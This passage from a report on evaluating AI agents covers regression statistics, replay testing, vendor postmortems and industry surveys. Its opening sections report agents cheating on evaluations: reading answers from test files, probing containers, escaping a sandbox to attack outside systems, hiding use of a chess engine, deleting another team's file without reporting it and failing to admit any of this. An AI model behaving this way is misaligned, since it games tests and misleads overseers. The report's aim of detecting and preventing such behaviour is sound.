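The agent played no part in the grader mistakes described so far, but it can also look for them. *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), defines cheating as an action that is outside the task's scope or against its rules, and that reaches the goal by a shortcut the task should not permit. The definition doesn't require intent to deceive.

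Cheating can greatly inflate scores. *Every Model Cheats* (Kouremetis, 2026), an article from the security company Dreadnode, reports an audit of all 1,518 transcripts from 22 models given 23 cybersecurity tasks under each of three prompts. With the ordinary prompt, the models passed 41.5% of the tasks on average but solved only 26.1% without cheating, so more than a third of the passes were false. Models cheated by searching the internet for published solutions, reading the answer from the test's own files, and examining the container they were running in.

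Earlier audits had found much less. Kouremetis cites one by the US standards agency NIST that detected cheating in 0.3% of the logs from a benchmark called Cybench. People confirmed each case of successful cheating, but NIST was using old logs collected for other purposes, and it warns that its detection tool may have missed some cases. The newer result may be higher because the models, the tasks or the thoroughness of the audit differed. These figures also come from security tests, where the assignment is to break into systems, and a refund agent may behave quite differently.

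Detecting cheating also requires a grader, which can itself be wrong. AISI used an LLM judge to read transcripts from its own security tests. It revised the judge several times to reduce false alarms, then checked it against cheating that people had found to estimate how much it missed. This check can't count cheating that both people and the judge missed, and AISI treats its rates as lower bounds. All five models attempted to cheat. *最新安全评估报告* (茄子, 2026), a Chinese news report, says the rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4.

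Asking the agent is no substitute for this. When AISI asked, the models did not reliably admit what they had done, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. They often didn't mention it in their written reasoning either.

Broken tasks make cheating more likely to decide the result, because cheating is the only way to pass an impossible task. AISI accidentally misconfigured one of its tests, making it impossible to solve. The model kept trying and eventually ran code on an outside internet service to try to reach AISI's evaluation systems, which set off a security alert. AISI says this did no damage. A more serious case followed in July 2026, when OpenAI agents taking a security test called ExploitGym escaped their sandbox and attacked Hugging Face. Faisal (2026) reports in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000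 messages as they looked for ways to deceive the automatic scorer.

Models differ widely in how often they cheat on more ordinary work. The *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, launched by the security company Gray Swan in December 2026, measures the share of runs in which an agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios, for 20 models. GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate, 0.8%. At the high end, Faisal reports 50.9% for Grok 4.7 and 62.8% for Gemini 3.8 Flash. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 4.1%, with a range from 1.2% to 7.8%. Intervals this wide make the order of the best models uncertain, but chance can't explain the gap between the highest and lowest rates.

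As Faisal describes it, Gray Swan's definition covers more than fooling a grader. It includes tampering with the scorer, reaching a goal in a way that undermines it, and crossing a boundary the agent should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free up space in a shared store of build files deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using, and finished without filing a report. A shop should worry about such behaviour in its refund agent, but the 62.8% does not mean that 62.8% of the model's scores on other tests are false.

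What counts as cheating can also depend on a few words in the prompt. Hoang (2026), in *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, told GPT-6 Astra that a test would measure "your ability to play chess", in an environment that contained a chess engine. Astra used the engine in all 20 runs. Hoang then added to the prompt a definition of the model's own ability as its own knowledge and reasoning. In all five runs with this definition, Astra read it, stopped using the engine and lost. Five runs can't show that the behaviour is gone completely, but the change is too large to be luck. Some apparent cheating may therefore be another case of instructions that leave out what the grader requires. But Astra never mentioned the engine in its final answers, which counts against this charitable reading because anyone who read only those answers would have been misled about how it won.

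However, clearer rules don't always work. Kouremetis's strictest prompt listed forbidden behaviours and warned that cheating meant automatic failure. It cut the cheating rate from 33.0% to 8.5%, but eight models still passed some tasks by cheating. The methods also shifted from searching the web to probing the test's infrastructure. Four models cheated more when told not to, though with only 23 runs per model under each prompt, small increases could be due to chance.

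It is safer to remove the opportunity to exploit a benchmark. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) audited ten benchmarks and found that all of them could be exploited, nine on almost every task, though this doesn't show that agents have actually done so. The cause was mostly a benchmark's overall design rather than its individual tasks, so one repair may protect hundreds of tasks. Anthropic found one such weakness in its own tests, where Claude gained an unfair advantage on some tasks by reading the version history left over from earlier trials. Starting every trial from a clean environment prevents this.

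A team can also plant shortcuts in tasks so that code can detect when an agent takes one, as Efroni (2026) did with Terminal-Bench tasks in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*. This avoids relying on human readers or LLM judges, both of which Efroni considers potentially unreliable at spotting such behaviour, but it can only count the planted shortcuts.

For the refund agent, the simplest protection is to grade a record that the agent can't edit. If the agent can mark a ticket as resolved, a test that checks only the ticket will pass a trial in which the customer got nothing. The payment provider's record of the $45 is much harder to fake.

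## Regression testing: methods, trials and failures that reached users

Once the shop trusts its graders, it will use them mostly to check whether the latest change has made the refund agent worse. The shop may have added a sentence to the prompt or switched to a newer model, or the provider may have altered a rented model without notice. *AgentAssay* opens with an invented example in which a support agent sends 93% of tickets to the right department on Monday but only 71% on Wednesday, after a silent update to the model. The team finds out from customers' complaints.

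### When a lower score is a regression

An unchanged agent can fail a test that it usually passes, so the definition of a regression has to refer to the success rate. If p_old and p_new are the true success rates of two versions, and δ is the smallest fall that the team cares about, there is a regression when

p_new < p_old − δ

The team can only estimate the true rates from success counts, so it must calculate how often chance alone would produce such a gap. Suppose the refund agent succeeds in nine of ten trials before a change and eight of ten after it. Fisher's exact test, a standard method for small counts, gives the probability that at least two of the three failures would fall to the new version if the change had no effect. That probability is 50%, so this result is no evidence of a regression. If the old version's score stayed at nine, the new version would have to drop to four successes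 before the probability fell below 5%.

To plan a test that can find a given fall, the team needs roughly this many independent trials of each version:

n = (z_α + z_β)² × [p_old(1 − p_old) + p_new(1 − p_new)] / (p_old − p_new)²

For an 80% chance of detection and a 5% risk of a false alarm, z_β is again 0.84, and z_α is 1.96 for a two-sided test. AgentAssay uses a one-sided test for regressions, which checks only for a fall and needs a z_α of 1.64.

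| Fall in success rate | Trials of each version, two-sided | One-sided |
|---|---|---|
| 93% to 71% | 44 | 35 |
| 93% to 88% | 536 | 423 |
| 99% to 94% | 209 | 164 |
| 50% to 45% | 1,562 | 1,231 |

A few dozen trials are enough to detect a collapse like the one in AgentAssay's example. A smaller fall, to 88%, would still raise misdirected tickets by about 70%, but detecting it takes twelve times as many trials.

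### Forty-four trials of one task

The shop could run the broken-kettle task 44 times on each version, but it would learn only about broken kettles. Suppose a new sentence in the prompt makes the agent mishandle one kind of complaint in ten, every time. A single task picked at random has a 90% chance of missing the fault, however often the shop repeats it. Eleven random tasks, run four times each, would include an affected one 69% of the time, while 44 different random tasks, run once each, would include one 99% of the time.

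Repeating a task is still the right way to find out whether that task has got worse. To learn how the agent will treat customers in general, the shop should spend its budget on more tasks first. If it runs several trials of each task, it has to group them by task in the analysis, because treating eleven tasks with four trials each as 44 independent results would usually make it too confident. *Rethinking the Value of Agent-Generated Tests for LLM-Based Software Engineering Agents* (2026) uses permutation tests that keep six models' outcomes on the same task in one group. To compare two versions of the refund agent, the shop could calculate the change in success rate on each task, then thousands of times reverse the sign of the change for randomly chosen tasks and average all the changes. If these averages are rarely as bad as the real one, the fall is probably not due to chance.

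Testing every task separately makes false alarms more likely. With 50 tasks and a 5% risk on each, a harmless change has a 92% chance of setting off at least one. AgentAssay applies the Holm–Bonferroni correction, under which the strongest of the 50 results counts only if chance would produce one that strong less than 0.1% of the time. This keeps the overall risk at 5%, but each task needs about two and a half times as many trials.

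### Capability suites and regression suites

Anthropic recommends keeping two suites of tasks. A capability suite holds tasks the agent can't yet do reliably. Its pass rate should start low, so the team has room to see improvement. A regression suite holds tasks the agent already does well, and its pass rate should stay close to 100%.

A high starting rate also makes falls easier to detect. Detecting a fall from 50% to 45% takes more than seven times as many trials as detecting one from 99% to 94% (see the table of sample sizes), because results near 50% vary most by chance.

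Tasks move from the capability suite to the regression suite as the agent improves. Suppose the refund agent fails most complaints that involve two orders, and the shop puts some of these in its capability suite. After months of work, the agent handles them almost every time. These tasks no longer measure progress, but they can still show whether the agent has lost the skill, so they "graduate", in Anthropic's term, to the regression suite. The shop then needs harder tasks for its capability suite. Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because the company's short coding tests did not capture the model's gains on longer work.

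A task should not move into the regression suite too soon. At 95% confidence, ten successes in ten trials are compatible with a true success rate as low as 74%. If the task moves then, later failures may look like a regression when the agent was never reliable. Ruling out a rate below 99% with the same confidence takes about 300 successes in a row. Few teams will pay for that many trials, so in practice most have to accept some tasks in the regression suite that the agent doesn't pass reliably.

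Even a sound test suite produces occasional failures. If an agent passes each of 50 tasks 99% of the time, at least one task will fail in about 40% of runs of the suite. A team that blocks a release after every failure will hold up many harmless changes, and its engineers may learn to ignore the tests. Rerunning the failed task several times before deciding whether to block the release wastes less time.

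Anthropic advises teams to start with 20 to 50 simple tasks drawn from real failures. That is far fewer than the formula requires for detecting small drops, but early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. The regression suite can then grow as each failure reported by a user becomes a new task.

### AgentAssay's three verdicts

AgentAssay, a software package released in March 2026, builds these statistics into an ordinary testing tool. The developer sets the number of trials and a threshold for the success rate. The package then calculates a 95% confidence interval for the agent's true success rate and returns a pass if the whole interval lies above the threshold, a fail if the whole interval lies below it, and an inconclusive verdict otherwise. With a threshold of 85%, an agent that succeeds in 45 of 50 trials gets an inconclusive verdict, because its true rate could be as low as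 79%. In 200 trials, it would need 180 successes to pass. When the package controls releases, a pass allows the new version to be released, a fail blocks it, and an inconclusive verdict leaves the decision to a person.

When comparing two versions, AgentAssay reports a regression only if the fall is unlikely to be chance and the measured fall is at least δ. If the true fall is exactly δ, the measured fall will be smaller than δ about half the time, so the rule will miss about half of these regressions, however many trials the team runs. AgentAssay's proof that it detects them at the chosen rate, such as 90%, leaves out the requirement that the measured fall be at least δ. A team that wants to catch ten-point falls should therefore set δ well below ten points.

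The main obstacle is cost. AgentAssay estimates that complex agent runs can cost $5 to $15 each, so running 50 tasks 100 times would cost $25,000 to $75,000 for every check. One remedy is to stop as soon as the evidence is clear. Abraham Wald's sequential probability ratio test, a method from the 1940s, does this with a running total. If the shop wants to tell a success rate of 90% from one of 80%, each success subtracts 0.12 from the total and each failure adds 0.69. The agent passes when the total reaches −2.25 and fails when it reaches 2.89. An opening streak of 20 successes or five failures ends the test. On average the test takes about 54 trials, roughly half as many as a fixed-size test with the same error rates. But it compares the agent with a fixed standard, so the shop must already know how well the old version did.

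AgentAssay's evaluation ran 7,605 trials with five models and three kinds of agent, and cost $227. In the main comparison, the agents passed every trial, so there was no drop in the success rate to detect. The sequential test stopped after 22 trials each time, 78% fewer than the fixed 100, because its running total moves by the same amount after each pass and so always reaches the stopping limit at the same point. This shows how many trials the method saves on an agent that never fails. It would save fewer on one whose success rate is near the pass threshold. The trials were also short, averaging between 106 and 561 tokens depending on the model.

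AgentAssay claims that "behavioural fingerprints" detected 86% of changes while pass-or-fail tests detected none. A fingerprint reduces each transcript to 14 numbers, such as how often the agent used each tool, how many steps it took and how much it cost, and a statistical test checks whether their averages have changed. But no success rate had fallen, so the pass-or-fail tests correctly showed no regression. An improvement can also change the fingerprint, for example when a refund agent learns to skip a redundant search. A changed fingerprint is a good reason to read some transcripts, but it doesn't show that the agent has got worse.

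The reported saving of 100% does not help a team that has just changed its agent either, because AgentAssay achieved it by analysing stored transcripts, and it states elsewhere that a new version has none. The team can instead reuse the old version's results, which halves the number of new trials. AgentAssay's developer is still preparing experiments that deliberately damage agents to test whether the package detects the damage.

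### Replaying a recorded failure

A team doesn't need hundreds of trials if it already knows exactly how the agent failed. Suppose the refund agent once mistook an order number for an amount and tried to pay a customer $48,213. The shop adds a $100 limit to its payment tool and wants to know whether the limit would have stopped that payment. Running the agent again may not answer this, because the model may not repeat its mistake.

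Chawla and Koul (2026), in *Chronicle*, record the run instead. A developer marks the agent's boundaries, the points where it calls the model, calls a tool or chooses what to do next. Chronicle saves the input and output each time a run reaches one. The developer then chooses which steps to replay from the recording and which to run again with new code. Chawla and Koul call this cut-point replay. For the refund it would work like this:

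1. The model's reply, with its request to pay $48,213, comes from the recording.
2. The payment tool runs with the new limit, in a copy of the shop's system where no money moves.
3. The agent continues from whatever the tool returns.
4. A line of code checks whether the tool refused the payment.

The mistaken request is the same every time, so one trial is enough. If the new code reaches a recorded boundary more or fewer times than the original run, the replay stops with an error, and the developer knows to make a new recording.

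Chawla and Koul tried the method on six failures, including a refund equal to the order number, the deletion of a production file, and a trade that sold about $190,000 of shares when the request was for about $1,000. In all six cases, the test failed the old code, passed the repaired code, and still passed after a harmless edit. A simpler test that replayed every step from the recording failed all three versions, because the repaired tool never ran.

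They also made 192 small alterations to the repaired tools, one at a time, to see which ones the tests would detect. The tests caught 51. Of the 141 they missed, 110 made no difference for the recorded input, and the other 31 changed only details that the tests were designed to ignore, such as a status label. None of the missed alterations let the recorded action through. But each recording tests only one input, so if somebody raised the shop's limit from $100 to $40,000 by mistake, the tool would still block the $48,213 payment and the test would still pass.

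This demonstrates only that the mechanism works, as Chawla and Koul acknowledge, and does not estimate how many regressions the method would catch. They wrote the failures, the repairs and the checks together, each agent had only three steps, and a simple program with fixed replies stood in for the model. In the cut-point tests, half of the model calls ran live; with a real model, those calls would cost money and their replies could vary. *Automated structural testing of LLM-based agents* (2026) also combines recorded runs, simulated model replies and automatic checks, and its evaluation is only qualitative.

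Replay is also much better for testing code than prompts. The recorded reply is the model's response to the old prompt, so it becomes outdated when the shop rewrites the prompt. A replay can show that the payment tool would refuse a bad request, but finding out whether the new prompt makes bad requests more common requires new trials with the real model.

### Rules that should hold in every run

Some testing methods save the time it takes to write the correct result for each task. In property-based testing, the shop states a rule that should hold for every request, such as that a refund never exceeds what the customer paid. A program then generates hundreds of random orders and looks for violations. Metamorphic testing compares the results of related runs, so nobody has to work out beforehand whether the first result was right. For example, rewording a complaint should not change the refund,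 and moving the delivery date further into the past should never turn a refusal into a refund.

Huo and colleagues recommend both as foundations for testing agents, since neither requires the agent to produce one exact output. They mention tools that have begun to apply such ideas, including ToolFuzz, which feeds unusual inputs to an agent's tools. They did not try the methods themselves, and conclude that no framework yet covers prompts, models, tools and memory together.

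Two runs with differently worded complaints may disagree by chance, just as two identical runs can. AgentAssay therefore suggests measuring how often a relation fails and suspecting a regression only when that rate rises by more than a set margin. Its experiments included metamorphic tests, but it reports their token use and running time, not which faults they found. An agent that refuses every refund would satisfy all three of the shop's rules, so the shop still needs tasks in which the agent has to give a refund.

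AgentAssay also proposes testing the suite itself by damaging the agent on purpose. The shop could delete the sentence that tells the agent to verify a customer's identity, then run its tests. If they all still pass, the suite would also miss a colleague's accidental deletion of that sentence. Replacing a word with a synonym, by contrast, should usually make no difference.

### What open-source projects test

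Published agent projects rarely test their prompts directly. *An Empirical Study of Testing Practices in Open Source AI Agent Frameworks* (Hasan, Li and colleagues, 2025) examined the tests in 39 agent frameworks and 439 applications. More than 70% of the testing effort went to tools and workflows, the parts that behave like ordinary software. Less than 5% went to the part where the model plans, and prompts appeared in about 1% of tests. Methods designed for varying output, such as the evaluation package DeepEval, were about as rare. Developers mostly relied on looser versions of familiar checks, such as whether an expected item appears somewhere in the output.

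Dai, Openja and colleagues (2026), in *A Large-Scale Empirical Study of Quality Assurance Practices and Gaps*, give a somewhat better picture. They reviewed 157 projects, each with at least 100 stars on the code-sharing site GitHub:

| Kind of test | Projects that have it |
|---|---|
| Conventional software tests | 137 (87.3%) |
| Security or safety tests | 95 (60.5%) |
| Evaluations, benchmarks or simulated attacks | 78 (49.7%) |
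| Tests of prompt injection or similar attacks | 8 (5.1%) |

(Prompt injection is text planted in a web page or file to redirect an agent.)

The two studies are compatible because they count different things. Dai and colleagues included a project among the 78 if it had at least one evaluation script, and they did not record whether anybody ran it. Hasan and colleagues counted individual tests, so in a project with one evaluation and 99 ordinary tests, evaluations would make up just 1% of the tests.

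The 1% figure may understate how much prompts are tested, since a test that runs the whole agent also exercises its prompt, and companies may keep evaluations in separate software that a study of public code wouldn't cover. Still, the figure suggests that many developers have applied the kinds of tests they already knew to agents. Public projects can do more. Google's Gemini CLI, a coding agent, has evaluations that check whether the agent chooses the expected sequence of tools. Hasan and colleagues attribute the rarity of the newer methods to a lack of knowledge or awareness, which would support the case for specialists. Cost could also explain it, since volunteers may not want to pay for thousands of model calls.

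### Releases that looked good in testing

Companies with large evaluation teams also release regressions. Their postmortems, the reports they publish after a failure, show how a regression can get past tests that a company trusts. These reports cover only the regressions that reached users, so readers can't tell from them how many the tests caught.

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users and encouraged their anger and impulsive plans. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Offline evaluations looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had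 no release test for sycophancy and released the update anyway. Users noticed within days, and OpenAI began to restore the old version on 28 April. It then said it would add sycophancy evaluations to its release process and let behaviour problems block a release even when the numbers looked good.

Running the same tests more times would not have helped, because none of them measured flattery. The trial with users may even have been misleading, because people tend to like flattery and the training had already rewarded the model for getting approval.

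### Faults in the servers

In August 2025, some users complained that Claude's answers had got worse. According to Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025), the early reports were hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. Anthropic began investigating in late August, when the complaints grew more frequent and persistent, and found three separate bugs in its infrastructure. One misrouted some requests to servers set up for much longer prompts. Another occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. The third came from a compiler and could make a server drop the most probable next token. According to InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025), the routing bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4 at its peak.

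Anthropic's evaluations had not detected the decline, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. A test that grades only the final outcome will pass a run in which the model made a mistake and corrected it, though a user who saw the mistake may well complain. Faults that affect few requests are also hard to find by testing. If a bug ruined 1% of requests, an agent's success rate would fall from 93% to about 92%, and by the formula, detecting that drop would take about 12,500 trials of each version.

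*Model output quality* (2025), Anthropic's public incident log, records that the company had deployed mitigations for all three bugs by 12 September. Anthropic also committed to making its evaluations more sensitive and running them continuously on the servers that customers use. Tests on a separate copy would have missed a fault that existed only in production.

### Three changes to Claude Code

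The following spring, users of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, complained for weeks that it had become forgetful and less intelligent. Fortune (2026) reported that some had cancelled their subscriptions and that a senior AI executive at the chip company AMD had called it "unusable for complex engineering tasks". In April 2026, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes:

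| Change | What the tests showed | Why it reached users | Reversed or fixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March: a lower default for how long the model thinks | Slightly lower intelligence and much less delay on most tasks | Anthropic thought the trade worthwhile, but many users did not | 7 April |
| 26 March: code meant to delete old reasoning once, after a session had been idle for an hour, deleted it on every later turn | No problem in code reviews, unit tests, end-to-end tests or staff use | The bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle, and two unrelated experiments helped to hide it | 10 April |
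| 16 April: a prompt instruction to keep text between tool calls to 25 words and most final answers to 100 | No regression in several weeks of testing | The evaluations were too narrow | 20 April |

InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026) reports that each change affected different traffic on its own schedule, so users described very different symptoms. At first, neither use by Anthropic's staff nor evaluations reproduced the problems. Anthropic says that users who sent feedback or posted specific examples online made it possible to find them.

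A more sensitive statistical test would have helped with only one of the three failures. The tests had correctly measured the effect of shorter thinking, but Anthropic made a product decision that misjudged how much users would mind. The deletion of old reasoning was an ordinary programming error, and thousands of trials would have missed it if every trial began in a new session. A single test that simulated an idle hour, then checked two turns later that the newer reasoning was still there, could have caught it.

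Only the length limit was the kind of regression that evaluation specialists look for. Anthropic found it by ablation, removing lines from the prompt one at a time and rerunning a broader set of evaluations. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7. Anthropic does not say how many trials it ran. If the score fell from 80% to 77%, detecting the drop reliably would take about 2,900 trials of each version of the prompt. When a team runs many evaluations, one score may also drop by chance, but that is less likely here because both models showed a similar drop.

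Anthropic now runs a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to Claude Code's system prompt, the standing instructions that precede the user's request. It still tests the prompt's lines individually, and it built tools that make prompt changes easier to review. Changes that might reduce intelligence will reach users gradually, after a waiting period. Anthropic also wants more of its staff to use the exact version customers have, since many had been using a build for testing new features.

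People in existing roles can handle some of these repairs. Programmers can test idle sessions, and product managers can weigh speed against intelligence. The evaluations run on every prompt change are the strongest evidence here that some of this work needs a permanent owner, because somebody has to maintain them for each model and decide whether a 3% drop is real.

### Is it the model or the product?

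In all three episodes, users complained that the AI had got worse, but the faults were in different parts of the system. OpenAI had changed the model itself. In 2025, Anthropic's models were intact, but its servers ran them incorrectly, which could affect any product that sent requests to those servers. In 2026, the faults were in the Claude Code harness, and Willison (2026) stresses that the models were not to blame. Developers who called the same models through Anthropic's programming interface were unaffected unless they had built on its Agent SDK, which shares parts of that harness.

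The shop can fix faults in its own prompt, tools and settings. If the fault is in the model or the provider's servers, the shop can only report it or switch to another provider or model.

To tell these cases apart, the shop could keep a small set of tasks that call the model directly, with fixed prompts and tool results, and run it alongside the tests of the full agent. If both scores fall by more than chance explains, the model or its host is the likely cause. If only the full agent's score falls, the shop should look first at its own recent changes.

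This comparison can mislead when a fault lies in the combination of a model and a prompt. A new model may do better on the fixed tasks but follow an old instruction too literally, making the full agent worse. To detect this, the shop has to test the old and new prompts with both the old and new models, four combinations in all, which is possible only while the provider still offers the old model.

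## Surveys and interviews: how teams evaluate agents today

OpenAI and Anthropic had evaluation suites that missed regressions, and many companies that run agents have no suite at all. The most detailed account of what these companies do instead comes from Pan and colleagues, who interviewed 20 teams and collected 306 survey responses between April and November 2025. When they presented the study at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, they counted only the 86 responses about agents in production or in a pilot.

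### People, judges and rules

Respondents could skip questions, and the figures on evaluation methods come from just 31 people. Of these, 74% had people check the agent's output, 52% used LLM judges and 42% used rules written in code. Pan and colleagues recruited through professional networks and events about agents, so the sample was not random. Even with a random sample of 31, the 95% confidence interval around the 74% would run from about 57% to 86%.

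The study's abstract also overstates the result by claiming that 74% "depend primarily on human evaluation". Respondents could choose several methods, so the answers show how many teams use human checks, not how many rely mainly on them. About three quarters of the teams that used an LLM judge also used human checks.

Two of the interviewed teams, one in insurance and one in cloud engineering, said they combine an LLM judge with expert review. The judge scores its confidence in each response, and experts review the low-confidence ones plus a random sample of the rest. The random sample lets experts find cases where the judge was confident but wrong. Another team used no automated methods and adjusted its agent by hand for each client.

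Fifteen of the 20 teams had no benchmark set, which Pan and colleagues define as a curated set of tasks with expected outputs. They relied on user feedback, monitoring and A/B tests, which give users different versions and compare the results. Of the other five teams, four built a set from material such as logs and support tickets, and one had experts label the answers from scratch. In the survey, only 39% of respondents had compared their agent with the software or staff that could do the same work. Without that comparison, a team can't tell whether a 90% success rate is an improvement.

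### Why so few teams have a test set

The interviewees gave several reasons. In regulated fields there is no public data to start from, so teams spent months collecting and labelling their own. A company that provides voice agents has to adapt them to each client's tools and local speech, so a test set written for one client is of little use for the next.

Feedback can also be slow or missing. A team can find out within minutes whether a coding agent's program compiles and passes its tests, but it may discover an insurance agent's mistake only after the mistake causes a financial loss or delays approval of a patient's treatment.

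These reasons don't apply equally to everyone. The shop with the refund agent wrote its own policy, can look up every payment and has years of old complaints. It could turn them into tasks, as those four teams did.

Prompts, harnesses and evaluations also come to fit one model's behaviour, which is why the team mentioned earlier kept old models running beside new ones. This makes a test set less worthwhile to build, because part of it may need rewriting when the model changes.

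Later evidence suggests that many companies have this problem. Marshall (2026), in *Swapping AI models is easier said than done*, reports on an October 2026 survey by the technology publication VentureBeat, which covered people who work on AI at companies with at least 100 employees. Nearly half (47%) said their company had replaced the model in a production system within the past year while keeping the application around it. Of those:

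- 70% needed at least a few weeks of extra engineering work, and 13% needed almost none
- 45% saw performance drop and had to rework the application, or went back to the old model

VentureBeat didn't ask which parts needed the work, so the weeks may have gone into prompts, tools, tests or something else. Ben Kus, chief technology officer of the software company Box, told Marshall that executives often wrongly assume a newer model will give better results. Box now tests models and harnesses together.

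Usage data also shows organisations staying on old models. Datadog's *State of AI Engineering* analyses traffic from more than a thousand customers of its monitoring software. In March 2026, 22% of these organisations still used GPT-4o, and a similar share used the much newer GPT-5.4. Organisations may be keeping the older model because they fear regressions, or because of price or inertia.

### Limiting the agent instead of testing it

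Respondents to Pan and colleagues' survey ranked reliability and related technical problems as their greatest difficulty, yet their agents were in use. The teams got them into use largely by restricting what the agents could do. Of 60 respondents, 68% said their agent ran for no more than about ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% said fewer than five.

By the formula p^n, an agent with a step accuracy of 99% completes a forty-step chain 67% of the time. If a person checks the work every ten steps and repairs any mistakes, each ten-step stretch succeeds 90% of the time. A failure then requires one correction instead of ruining the whole task, but only if the person notices the mistake.

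Teams also limit the damage an agent can do. Six of the 20 teams gave the agent read-only access. For example, an agent that diagnoses outages writes a report, and an engineer carries out the repair. Three teams confined the agent to a sandbox or a simulated environment. One team gave the agent its user's access rights but found that it could get around them when tools and documents had conflicting permissions, so the limits need testing too.

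The shop could have its refund agent draft each refund for a support manager to approve, and use the manager's decisions as a regression test. Suppose the manager approves 95% of drafts before a change to the prompt and 90% after it. By the one-sided formula for regression tests, the shop needs about 340 refunds from each version to detect the drop, which takes less than two days per version at 200 refunds a day. Meanwhile, the manager would stop the bad refunds. The test is cheap and fairly safe, but it finds the fault only after release and makes some real customers wait. The manager also has to open the order itself, because the agent's summary can be accurate but describe the wrong order.

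Datadog found that 59% of requests to agents involved a single service call, and only 18% involved three or more. These figures are consistent with agents being simple, but they don't confirm the 68% because a service call is not the same as a step.

### A larger survey from a company that sells evaluation tools

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, ran a much larger public survey for its *State of Agent Engineering*, with 1,340 responses between 18 November and 2 December 2025. The survey asked about observability (recording what an agent does so that engineers can inspect it) and two kinds of evaluation. Offline evaluation tests the agent on a stored set of tasks, usually before release. Online evaluation scores how the agent handles real traffic after release.

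| | All respondents | Those with agents in production |
|---|---|---|
| Some form of observability | 89% | 94% |
| Detailed records of individual steps | 62% | 71.5% |
| Offline evaluation | 52.4% | not reported |
| Online evaluation | 37.3% | 44.8% |
| No evaluation | 29.5% | 22.8% |

At least 36% of respondents therefore record what their agents do without testing them on stored tasks. Recording is easier than testing because software can save every transcript automatically, while testing a refund task requires somebody to decide what counts as a correct refund.

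LangChain sells observability and evaluation tools, and the survey respondents were self-selected. Nearly two thirds worked in technology, and half worked at companies with fewer than 100 people. People who answer a survey about agent engineering probably evaluate their agents more than average, so evaluation rates among all companies with agents may well be lower.

The two surveys agree on the use of LLM judges, at 53% for LangChain and 52% for Pan and colleagues. LangChain's figure for human review is lower, 60% against 74%, but Pan and colleagues' sample of 31 is too small to establish a difference. Half of LangChain's respondents test offline, whereas only a quarter of the interviewed teams had a benchmark set. These last two figures are hard to compare because only twenty teams were interviewed and the definitions differ. A team can test offline by using an LLM judge on stored tasks,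 without writing down any expected outputs.

The two surveys may also count human approval differently. If a manager approves every refund an agent proposes, Pan and colleagues would class that as human evaluation, but an engineer at the same company could reasonably have told LangChain that it doesn't evaluate its agent.

The surveys differ far more on how many companies have agents in production. In LangChain's survey, 57% did. In *AI Agents in Production 2025* (2025), a survey by Cleanlab, another company that sells reliability tools, only 95 of 1,837 respondents (5%) did. Cleanlab counted only agents in live use, not pilots, but the gap is so wide that the two companies must also have surveyed very different people. Even among Cleanlab's 95 respondents with agents in production, fewer than one in three were satisfied with their observability and guardrails, and most had built their own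 evaluation methods.

### What moved in 2026

More large companies now have agents to test. *The state of AI in 2026*, a McKinsey survey (Tinkoff, Van der Veken and Chui, 2026), found that 40% of respondents at companies with over $1 billion in revenue were scaling agents, up from 27% a year earlier. The share at smaller companies stayed at 22%. It is harder to tell whether companies also test more, because the later surveys asked different questions from LangChain's.

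Several of the surveys examined whether tests can be trusted. VentureBeat's *The agent evaluation gap* (2026) covered 157 enterprises. Half had released an agent or other LLM feature that passed their evaluations and then failed a customer. Only 5% fully trusted automated evaluation, and 17% had no dedicated tool for it. About a quarter ran real-time quality checks on live traffic.

*The share of enterprises trusting AI agents to make production changes* (Plumb, 2026) reports that in VentureBeat's August survey, 61% of organisations that run evaluations before release had experienced such a failure. The earlier 50% covers all the enterprises, so the two figures don't show a rise. They also don't show that evaluations are useless, because they leave out the faults that evaluations caught. A company with one failure in a hundred releases counts the same as a company with one failure in two.

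The August survey also appeared to show a sharp loss of confidence in automated evaluation. Among organisations with autonomous agents, 56% let some changes go live on automated evaluation alone or were building towards it, down from 75% in July. The share that expected to keep human approval rose from 20% to 42%. Plumb notes that the August sample included more people who make final purchasing decisions, but the drop appeared within that group too.

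However, the two surveys drew on separate groups of volunteers, and the share using OpenAI's evaluation tools rose from 31% to 59% in the same month. Companies rarely adopt tools that fast, so the samples probably differed in ways other than seniority. Those differences may also explain some of the apparent loss of confidence.

Human approval is still common. In VentureBeat's July and August surveys, more respondents picked human review than any other area as their fastest-growing reliability expense, though its lead over observability in August was too small to mean much. According to The Agile Brand Guide's *New Riverbed Global Survey Finds Agentic AI is Reshaping IT* (2026), a survey by the monitoring company Riverbed found that 90% planned to pursue autonomous IT, yet 77% required human approval.

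### Nobody in charge

Two surveys from late 2026 covered who is responsible when an agent goes wrong. *AI agent observability is struggling to keep up with hallucinations* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on 2,050 IT and engineering staff surveyed by Splunk, which sells observability software. Although 62% often relied on agents to work out why a system had broken, 56% could not measure the quality of the agents' output. 38% said their organisation had not decided whether data scientists, infrastructure engineers or the security team are responsible for an agent that goes wrong.

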